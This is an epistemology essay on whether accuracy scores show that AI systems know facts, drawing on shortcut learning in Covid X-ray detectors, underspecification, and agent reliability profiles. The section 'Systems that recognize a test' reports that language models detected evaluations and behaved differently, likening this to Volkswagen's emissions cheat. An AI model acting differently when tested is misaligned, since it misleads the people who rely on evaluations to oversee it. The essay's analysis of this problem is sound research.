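Suppose a model can name 98% of the world's heads of government, and a quarter of countries replace theirs each year. After one year the model is right about 73.5% of them, and after two years about 55%. Its answers about capitals would hardly get worse, because countries rarely move or rename their capitals. Two models with the same score can therefore need retesting at very different times, depending on which facts they were tested on. A search tool helps, but the model's answers then also depend on the tool and the pages it finds.

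A model that is out of date about prime ministers may still know that Canberra is Australia's capital. The same is true of someone who has spent two years at an Antarctic research station. A reliabilist can explain this by measuring reliability separately for facts that change often and facts that rarely do. But the model may sound equally sure about both, so the user has to work out which facts could have changed.

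Using a system can also change the cases it is applied to, which researchers call *performativity*. *Beyond transparency* describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received. If a hospital had sent such patients home because of the rating, they would have lost that care, and the rating could have become false.

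With a general-purpose language model, it is hard even to say when a distribution shift has occurred. Grote and colleagues ask whether testers can still separate data inside the training distribution from data outside it when a model is trained on virtually the whole internet. They also ask how anyone can precisely estimate the performance of a model whose uses have no clear limits.

### Changes in the system

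Developers may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. They may also change its instructions, search tool or the documents it can consult. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, as Reynolds does, that testers should assess the whole deployment, not just the model. Their description of a deployment also includes its access rights, where it runs and when the configuration was in force.

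An update can also change which answers are wrong without changing the score. If a school had warned its pupils about the four capitals the old version got wrong, the new version might get those right and four others wrong.

### Systems that recognize a test

Between about 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The tests accurately measured exhaust emissions, but the results did not carry over to ordinary driving.

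AI systems can have a similar flaw even if nobody built it in. Evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 found that leading language models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some then behaved differently. Most of these evaluations tested conduct, such as whether a model breaks rules, rather than factual knowledge. But factual tests also have recognizable features, such as tidy wording and lettered options, and a model trained on many exams may answer more carefully when a question looks like it came from one.

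Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it treats a question as part of a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of test questions, it will score

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% = 96.4%

If the system mistakes 10% of real questions for test questions, its rate in use will be 90.8%. Asking more test questions would make the test estimate of 96.4% more precise without bringing it closer to 90.8%.

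Hsu and colleagues list protection against this problem among their open research questions. One partial remedy is to make tests resemble real use, for instance by taking questions from users' requests, with their permission. Another is to have people check a random sample of the answers the system has already given to users. These checks also detect distribution shifts and the effects of updates, though only after some users have received wrong answers.

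### Underspecification

A system can perform badly under new conditions even if its developers trained it on good data and tested it honestly. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trace many such failures to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

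A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a program predicts a quantity from two measurements, a and b, using the formula

prediction = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose also that a and b are equal in every training case and every test case, and that the right answer is always their common value. Then any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. In a new case with a = 300 and b = 100, the program predicts 300 if w₁ is 1, 100 if w₁ is 0, and 200 if both weights are one half. The test data contain nothing to show which of these is right.

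Large neural networks have millions of weights or more, so many more such differences are possible. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images. They tested all 80 on standard photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points.

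| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on standard photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If their scores on the pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best copy would have labeled about 25% correctly and the worst about 14%. A copy's score on standard images was little help in predicting its score on distorted ones, since the correlations between the two were too weak to distinguish from zero.

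The table also shows that underspecification was not the main reason for the poor results. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 percentage points on average, far more than the difference between its copies. The standard score was useful for choosing between the two kinds of classifier, since BiT beat ResNet-50 on every kind of image, but not for choosing among copies of one kind. D'Amour and colleagues note that larger models with more training data tend to improve on standard and changed images together.

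Models with equal scores may also disagree about individual cases, so replacing one with another can change many labels without changing the accuracy. Two equally accurate copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the standard photographs on average, and to 51% of the ObjectNet images.

In a medical example, the researchers made 10 copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the actual rate of disease about equally well for four familiar types of camera, but the two differed markedly with the unfamiliar one. A clinic with that camera could have received either copy, and the standard test would not have shown which was better.

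Developers replaced all of these models long ago, but more recent results on language models fit the pattern. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, answers with equally perfect records differed in how well they withstood interference. For a reliabilist, then, two systems with the same score could differ in whether they know a fact. To tell them apart, testers need *stress tests*, which separate results by group, change the source of the cases, or alter one feature of a case at a time.

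### Computational reliabilism

If a score can't settle whether a system will be reliable in use, other evidence is needed, and *computational reliabilism* is an account of what that evidence is. Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations. Their paper *Grounds for trust* (2018) argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. On this account, no one has to follow the computation step by step, which is often impossible. The paper named four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the program is correct and matches observations, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

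In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*:

- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, and tolerance of new conditions.
- *Scientific practice* covers the expertise of the people who build the system and how well its categories fit established knowledge.
- *Social scrutiny* covers debate, attempts to repeat the results, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities.

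For the capitals test, the score is an indicator of technical performance. Having geographers decide how to treat Bolivia would count as scientific practice, and letting outsiders rerun the test and dispute the answer key would count as social scrutiny.

Durán's main example of why scores are not enough is a 2016 program by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, which sorted ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features. Trained and tested on more than 1,850 photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of them correctly, but AUROC measures how well a program ranks cases.) When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting alone did not explain the original result. Durán argues that people still weren't justified in believing the program's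 outputs, because its categories had no connection with what researchers know about crime, such as its social causes or legal definition.

A simple reliabilist could reply that if the program were right about 95% of new faces, it would not matter that it is disconnected from criminology. But there is little reason to expect that accuracy on new faces, and Durán doubts that it would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. On the reliabilist's view, reliability is still just the rate of true outputs, and scientific practice and social scrutiny are evidence about whether that rate will hold. Durán's working definition seems to allow this, since under it a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, and the indicators are the means of achieving that.

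Scrutiny can also show where a system's outputs apply. Researchers used the BenevolentAI software to search the medical literature and other data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defenses against viruses and so might harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers accepted this limit, and further laboratory work supported the drug's use for other patients. Durán also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had been a success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgment of local doctors. This was a reason not to assume that the American record would carry over, although the disagreement alone didn't show that Watson was wrong.

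The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a high success rate can coexist with rare but very serious errors. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record places one innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys thinks people should stop calling it reliable. Durán replies that such an error shows an indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. An indicator is inadequate if it holds only under certain conditions. For example, a record of recognizing bare faces was inadequate once people began wearing masks. An indicator was missing when the program NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug abuser because prescriptions for the patient's pets were in the patient's name. But if an error does not recur when someone reruns the program under similar conditions, Durán counts it as bad luck and keeps the favorable assessment.

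This reply is useful for deciding what to investigate after a serious error, but less useful beforehand, because nobody who relied on NarxCare had a list of missing indicators.

### Does the account presuppose a well-ordered setting?

Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide. A history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence of reliability only where people already agree on what counts as success and when to trust a result. Machine learning often disrupts that agreement. For example, judges and scholars disagree about how much weight a court should give to a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. If experts can't agree on how to use such a program, their opinions can't easily establish that it is reliable.

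Durán's 2025 paper discusses Grote and colleagues' survey but treats it mainly as a work about methods for building reliable systems, so it doesn't answer the objection. *Beyond transparency* begins to answer it. It presents the indicators as provisional and open to correction, and it expects communities to disagree about methods, values and evidence. On this view, the argument over risk estimates in court is part of the process that will eventually show whether the estimates are reliable, and for what.

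That answer is persuasive when a fact that everyone accepts can eventually settle the disagreement. Doctors who disagreed about baricitinib could wait for further experiments. The answer is less persuasive for a program that predicts reoffending, because the court's decision changes the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison because of a high estimate, nobody will find out what the defendant would have done if released. Questions about capitals are among the easier cases, since people agree on how to check nearly all the answers.

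### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people could accept opaque AI systems in medicine on the same basis. Knowledge of drugs often rests on observed associations with little theory behind them, and much the same is true of machine learning. Medical researchers handle this uncertainty with randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance. Perhaps such trials can also show that an AI system works when its mechanism is unknown.

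Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, find a gap in this argument. Drug trials succeed despite the missing theory and mechanism, so the lack of the same things in AI systems does not imply that trials will succeed for AI. They conclude that the comparison is a useful source of ideas for testing AI but does not prove that the same tests will work.

The main idea they take from it is that drug trials establish the conditions under which a molecule is a treatment, including the right dose, schedule, patients, and precautions. Researchers find the limits of these conditions gradually, and a doctor then judges whether a new patient falls within them. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish reliability under the tested conditions from reliability in a new context, and argue that a good record of the conditions helps people judge the latter. For an AI system, the record would cover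 the intended users, the equipment, the source and quality of the data, the performance measures, and the system's purpose.

In one trial of AI, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women in a breast cancer screening program to have their scans read either by two radiologists or by a radiologist with an AI system. Early results for about 80,000 women, which Ratti and Zuchowski cite, showed similar detection rates and much less work for the radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published fuller results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covering about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

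A trial like this overcomes some weaknesses of an ordinary test. The patients were people who had come for screening, not cases picked from an archive. The researchers also measured how well radiologists did with the system's help, which matters more to patients than the system's own score. But the result concerns one system in one country's screening program. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but a developer can update a program every month and may replace the tested version before a long trial ends. Grote and colleagues add that trials of machine learning raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

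We also learn little about knowledge from the comparison with drug trials. A successful trial justifies doctors in prescribing a drug, but it isn't evidence that the drug knows anything. Ratti and Zuchowski explicitly say that the reliability they discuss concerns outputs and how people use them, not beliefs.

### What a certificate should state

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues describe in detail what a record of tested conditions could look like for AI agents in banks and other financial firms. They wrote it partly because the US federal banking agencies had left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

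Each *Agent Reliability Profile* makes a testable claim that a particular deployment works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary covers how much the agent does without human approval, the setting in which it works, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. The profile also records the evidence, the minimum results, the period for which the claim holds, and the changes that would void it. At the lowest of three levels of assurance, the firm only describes its agent. At the second, the firm runs its own tests, and at the highest, an independent assessor does the testing.

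One of their examples is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering in retail accounts. It may read case files, draft an account of what happened and recommend a decision. It may not close a case or contact a customer, and an analyst must approve every decision. The profile covers two patterns of suspicious activity and excludes others, such as sanctions evasion. It lasts for one month, or until a material change to the model, its tools, its controls or the types of case.

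The approval requirement is part of what the assessors test. If the records show that analysts accept nearly every recommendation at a glance, the agent has more independence in practice than the profile indicates. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect recommendations to see whether the analysts catch them.

Following the same plan, a certificate for the capitals test could add results, exclusions and an expiry date to the designer's original declaration:

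| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | One named version of the model, with its instructions and no web access |
| Range | One question for each of 200 countries and territories, equally weighted |
| Conditions | Plain questions in English, each in a fresh session |
| Minimum results | 95% overall, and 95% for places whose capital is not their largest city |
| Measured results | 98% overall and 90% for that group, with confidence intervals |
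| Exclusions | Other languages, other subjects, and users who dispute the answer |
| Expiry | After one year, or after any change to the model, its instructions or a country's capital |

Under Hsu and colleagues' rules, the model would not get this certificate, because it must meet each minimum separately. The developer would need a new declaration and a new test to certify the model for a range that excludes countries like Australia. The narrower certificate would also be of little use to a pupil who wants to know about Australia.

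Some certificates of this kind will have legal force. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no minimum percentage, but the provider must state in the instructions the system's levels of accuracy and the measures used. A program that marked pupils' exams would probably count as high-risk, while one that answered their questions about capitals probably would not.

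The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The profiles and Article 15 both concern fitness for a purpose, which is different from knowledge. Hsu and colleagues define an agent's reliability as assurance that it will stay within its intended bounds. The money-laundering agent must not invent facts, but it could meet that condition while knowing little about money laundering, by drafting very cautious accounts and referring every difficult case to an analyst. Another agent might know far more and still fail because it once tried to close a case without approval.

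## Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a system is highly accurate across a suitable range of cases, and remains so when conditions change and in real use. Whether its correct answers are knowledge then depends on the sixth premise of the certification argument, that a true belief from such a process is knowledge. The stopped clock gave one reason to doubt this premise. Another is that a system may be right because of a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no proper connection with it.

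### The Covid X-ray detector

Early in the Covid pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined how such networks detected it. The Covid-positive images often came from one collection and the Covid-negative images from another, so a network could tell the two groups apart by any systematic difference between the collections.

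The researchers recreated this situation. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. Their second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but its positive and negative images also came from separate collections. They trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other one.

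DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or slightly more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in them.

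To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers first made *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the markers that show which side of the body is which.

The researchers then made counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to look for a detector to give the opposite diagnosis. They trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the borders of the images. The detectors reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

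The lungs in these images changed along with the background, although Vandenburgh describes the images as healthy lungs combined with background features from Covid patients. Changing only the background would have been a cleaner experiment. The images show that both genuine signs of disease and shortcuts could separate the collections, but not how much the detectors depended on each.

Editing one feature by hand gives better evidence. This table converts the detector's output for three edited X-rays into probabilities of Covid:

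| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the side marker of a positive one | About 1 in 1,000,000 | Just under 50% |
| Positive image receives the side marker of a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

The researchers compared each edit with 1,000 similar edits that used random patches of the same size. At most four of the 1,000 changed the output as much as the real edit did. The detector therefore depended heavily on features that have nothing to do with Covid, although none of the three edits reversed a diagnosis.

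Testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, if more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, a network that uses X-rays to infer a patient's sex will detect Covid more accurately at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize patients' sex well in both datasets, and concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

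The problem came partly from how the data was collected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Few patients were probably affected, since DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

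### Safety and sensitivity

These detectors do not meet the certification argument's standard of reliability, because their performance did not carry over to new hospitals. Vandenburgh therefore imagines a detector that still relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders but is highly accurate in practice. According to process reliabilism, a doctor who believes its outputs is justified. Vandenburgh grants this but doubts that the doctor knows whether a patient has Covid, because the output depends partly on how the patient happened to stand. This resembles a Gettier case, except that the luck is in the process and not in its surroundings.

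Vandenburgh's argument concerns the knowledge of people who use a system. If the system itself has beliefs, the same requirements apply to them.

On this view, reliability makes errors unlikely overall, but knowledge also requires that the particular belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers express this in terms of "possible worlds", which are ways things could have been. Worlds very similar to the actual one are "nearby", and less similar ones are more remote.

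*Safety:* in nearby situations where the person holds the belief, it is true.

*Sensitivity:* in the nearest situations where the belief is false, the person does not hold it.

If B(p) means that the person believes p, and □→ stands for "if the first were so, the second would be so", the two conditions are

safety: B(p) □→ p

sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)

The conditions differ, although they look equivalent. Safety is only about nearby situations, while sensitivity is about the nearest ones where p is false, which may be quite remote. Robert Nozick made sensitivity part of a well-known definition of knowledge in 1981. *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) explains that Nozick also required that the person would believe p if it were true.

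If someone correctly reads 8:14 from a stopped clock, their belief fails both conditions, because if they had looked a minute later, they would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong. A belief can also meet one condition and fail the other, as in an example from Fred Dretske. A visitor to an ordinary zoo sees a zebra and believes that it is not a mule painted with stripes. The belief is safe because zoos hardly ever paint mules, but it is not sensitive because the visitor would still have held it if the animal had been a painted mule.

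A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, but this test is too weak for facts as stable as Australia's capital. Canberra is the capital in every nearby situation, so a reader's belief that it is the capital is safe even if it came from an atlas with scrambled capitals. That atlas could easily have had "Lima" next to Australia, and the reader would have believed it. Many philosophers therefore ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief, even a different one. For a language model, nearby situations might include another run of the same question or a copy trained with a different random seed.

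### Distance between data and distance between situations

To apply the safety condition, we need to decide which situations are nearby. Vandenburgh gives two examples of why we can't decide this by measuring the distance between their inputs, such as the average difference between the pixels of two images.

The distance between two images doesn't always match how much the situations behind them differ. If a patient stands a few centimeters further to the left, hardly anything about the situation has changed, but nearly every pixel may be different because the whole image has moved. Now suppose a patient does not have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and replaced the patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The distance between those two images is zero, although a great deal about an ordinary hospital visit would have to change for it to involve a hacker.

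Any measure based only on the input has this limitation, and so does Buijsman's similarity measure if its features leave out what matters. Vandenburgh thinks that a formal measure of distance between situations is worth developing, but that people would have to check it against their existing judgments about which beliefs are safe. This risks circularity. If someone calls a situation nearby only because they have already decided that the belief isn't knowledge, the safety condition doesn't explain why it isn't.

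### Purely statistical evidence

A belief can be very probably true without being safe. In the Blue Bus case, a court might correctly blame a company for a crash because it runs 80% of the buses. But another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the court would have reached the same conclusion. An eyewitness who read the name on the bus gives a different kind of evidence, because the witness would probably have read another name if the bus had belonged to another company.

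In a more extreme case, someone holds one of a million lottery tickets, exactly one of which wins. After the draw, but before hearing the result, this person believes the ticket has lost. The belief has a 99.9999% chance of being true, yet many philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Most would say the person knows after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a million. The earlier belief therefore fell short of knowledge for some reason other than its probability.

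No success rate short of 100% removes this doubt. Suppose someone proposes that a true belief is knowledge if the process behind it is right with probability t. In a lottery with N tickets, believing that a given ticket has lost is right with probability 1 − 1/N, which exceeds t whenever

N > 1 / (1 − t)

If t is 99.99%, any lottery with more than 10,000 tickets is large enough. A stricter t only requires a bigger lottery.

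Medical tests can have the same problem. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will be right most of the time, even if its outputs are unrelated to the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, a program that always prints "healthy" is right for 980 and misses all 20 who are ill. Its 98% accuracy equals the model's score on the capitals test. In the first of the two Covid datasets, only 408 of 112,528 images were positive, so a program that never reported Covid would have been 99.6% accurate.

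Testers can easily catch this program by scoring ill and healthy patients separately. But suppose a hospital's staff happen to put a certain side marker on every Covid patient's X-ray and on no others. A program that looks only at the marker will then score 100% in both groups, although the staff could easily have used the markers differently. So even a perfect score on actual cases doesn't show that the program knows who has Covid. For that, it would also have to be right in every situation that could easily have arisen, including many that never occur and so won't appear in a random sample of real cases.

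The lottery example may prove too much, however, because it could imply that people know much less than they think. Jonathan Vogel, who devised the petrol gauge example, also described someone who has parked a car on the street and believes it is still there. Thieves steal a small share of parked cars every day, so the owner seems to be in much the same position as the ticket holder. If the ticket holder doesn't know the ticket has lost, perhaps the owner doesn't know where the car is.

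### Fake barns and SARS

Unlike the marker-reading program, a process can use the right features and still produce an unsafe belief because of where it takes place. In Goldman's 1976 example, someone drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. The driver happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. The driver's eyesight is good and the belief is true, but many philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because the driver could easily have been looking at a façade.

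Vandenburgh describes a similar case, in which a Covid detector distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses can be reliable and safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. But if the hospital has many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS and the result would have been the same.

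Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the detector's output, is high enough. Suppose the first hospital's detector labels 501 patients as having Covid, of whom 500 have Covid and one has SARS. The probability of SARS given that label is 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the second hospital's detector gives that label to 500 patients with Covid and 250 with SARS, the probability is 250/750, or about 33%.

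This suggestion fits badly with the lottery. If a possibility needed a probability of at least, say, 1% to be nearby, winning with one ticket in a million would not be nearby, and the ticket holder would know that the ticket had lost. Vandenburgh says only that possibilities above some threshold are nearby. Less probable ones could therefore be nearby too, but something else would have to determine which.

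A reliabilist can explain the barn and SARS cases without the safety condition by measuring reliability over a local range of cases. Looking is an unreliable way to identify barns in that area, and the detector's positive results are right only two-thirds of the time in the second hospital. Philosophers also disagree about the barn case. Ernest Sosa, who helped introduce the safety condition, later allowed that the driver has knowledge of a basic kind.

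If the surroundings do matter, a system could lose knowledge without changing. Vandenburgh mentions that as people fill social media with AI-generated pictures, a viewer may no longer be able to know from a photograph alone that an event happened, even if the photograph is genuine.

### Adversarial inputs

People sometimes deceive an image classifier deliberately, by making tiny changes to an image that cause the classifier to mislabel it. Vandenburgh thinks a system this easy to fool can still know things. People can be fooled too. A skilled liar can fool a good listener, and a zoo could fool its visitors with painted mules, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know that they are looking at zebras.

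On this view, what matters is how likely an attack is where people use the system, not whether one is possible. A hospital could protect its detector by making it harder to fool or by keeping attackers away from the images. Vandenburgh notes that attackers are harder to exclude from systems that detect automated accounts on social media, because anyone can post there and the owners of those accounts want to avoid detection. Such systems may need to resist attacks directly. A language model that reads web pages is probably in a similar position, since anyone can publish false statements online.

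### An irrelevant feature that never causes an error

Relying on an irrelevant feature does not always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh shows this with a very small model whose task is to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, which is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the task. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and that x is 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs:

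| x | y | z | Reported x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

When x and y are both 1, changing y to 0 lowers z from 1.3 to 1. Someone using a method that explains outputs by their most influential features could reasonably conclude that y contributed. But the model gives the correct answer for all four inputs, so each of its answers is safe.

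The size of the influence matters. If we replace 0.3 with another number c, then z is 1 + c when both inputs are 1, so the model gives a wrong answer if c is −0.5 or lower. With c = −0.6, for example, z is 0.4 and the model reports that x is 0. The X-ray edits can be read the same way. Changing the side marker hardly affected the diagnosis of the positive image, but it moved the negative image so close to a positive diagnosis that one more small change might have reversed the result.

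Saliency maps therefore give only provisional evidence of a problem. The example also shows that safety is weaker than the requirement to use only the right reasons, although Vandenburgh introduces safety to make that requirement precise.

A system could even rely entirely on something other than the lungs and still give safe answers. Suppose nurses stamp a patient's X-ray if and only if a laboratory test has found Covid, under a procedure so strict that they could not easily make a mistake. A program that reads the stamps would know who has Covid, if it can know anything, in the same way as a clerk who reads the patients' files. It still could not diagnose Covid from the lungs in an X-ray. A system that relies on a shortcut may therefore lack the ability that testers meant to measure and still know the fact.

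### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

Testers can create some of the nearby situations that the safety condition concerns. Vandenburgh's example is a classifier that correctly labels a gull over water. The tester replaces the gull with a warbler and keeps the water. If the classifier still labels the bird a gull, its original answer was unsafe. However, gulls live near water and most warblers don't, so the tester has to decide whether a warbler over water is a nearby or remote situation.

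A tester can't change which city is a country's capital, but can look at questions where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. One possible shortcut is to name the country's largest city, which would have been right for 160 of the 200 countries in the invented test. The model was right about 36 of the other 40, so it was not simply following the shortcut. Its 160 other correct answers don't help to settle this, because knowing the capital and naming the largest city give the same answer for those countries, such as "Paris" for France. If the model's four mistakes all named the largest city, the shortcut probably still had some influence, much as y did in the small model.

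In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models that take both images and text, using multiple-choice questions about medical images from six existing tests. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with everything provided, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

These figures show that there are other ways to reach the right answer, but not that models use them when the image is available. The researchers therefore removed one clue at a time. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove this difference while keeping the image, the medical point and the correct answer. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options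 2.9 points less often, which suggests the rewriting did not just make the questions harder in general. But a rewritten option may also have become more medically plausible, so length may not explain the whole change.

Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues. Without the image, accuracy on these was 5.2%, well below the 20% that guessing would give on five-option questions. This is probably because the researchers chose questions partly for how much they depended on the image. They do not claim that the set is free of shortcuts.

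### Answering questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six tests of visual understanding, but removed the images without telling the models. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. In a separate experiment, models described details of missing images more than 60% of the time.

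Guessing accounts for only part of the 70–80%. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed among four options without them would get 25%, keeping 31% of its accuracy. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI (2025)*, clinicians selected 175 questions that they agreed no one could answer without the image. Without it, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored just 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer, which was the more sensible response.

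Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the practice questions from a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On the test's held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. By the usual measure, it was excellent at reading chest X-rays, but its success came from patterns in the questions and answers. It would probably fail if testers paired the same questions with X-rays of different patients.

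This is the clearest evidence that a model can score highly without answering for the right reasons. But it comes from only one kind of test. The model might fail better tests built from other sources or with swapped images, so the result does not show that a system could pass *every* reliability test this way.

### Tracing the source of an answer

We may also want to know whether a language model's answer came from the text it was given or from what it stored in training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) presents a classifier that estimates this from a model's internal activations.

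They took passages from Wikipedia and tested which names a model could supply without seeing the passage. If it could supply a name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to find it in the text. They recorded the model's activations as it began its answer, or as it finished the name, and trained simple classifiers on them to tell the two kinds of case apart.

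For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best classifiers reached F1 scores of about 0.95 to 0.96. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. A simpler version identified the source correctly in 92% to 99% of cases on two other sets of questions.

The classifiers could also have relied on shortcuts. Brink and colleagues found that a program given the passages without the activations scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave some clues. When they put the right answer in an unrelated passage as a decoy, the simpler classifier's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's fell to 0.54, which is nearly random.

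Using the wrong source increased errors by up to about 70% when a model needed its memory but relied on misleading text, and by about 30% when it needed the text but relied on its memory. However, many answers from the right source were still wrong.

This could help a tester decide whether a model recalled "Canberra" or copied it from the prompt, but it can't show whether the source was good. The model might have learned the name from an unreliable website, and an answer copied from an official document may be better founded than one from memory.

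### The reliabilist reply

A reliabilist can accept all these findings and deny that wrong reasons matter in themselves. According to Vandenburgh, Mishra argued in 2021 that a strange explanation of a model's output is a problem only to the extent that it leads to errors in practice. Durán and Formanek also warned against drawing quick conclusions from attempts to interpret opaque systems. On this view, the Covid detectors were bad because they failed in new hospitals, and the side markers only explain why they failed.

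The reliabilist's reply is strongest when a shortcut is certain to last. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that Covid is more likely. DeGrave said this shortcut isn't wrong in itself, since age can be real evidence. If the association held everywhere people used the system, a reliabilist would see no reason to call its correct answers lucky.

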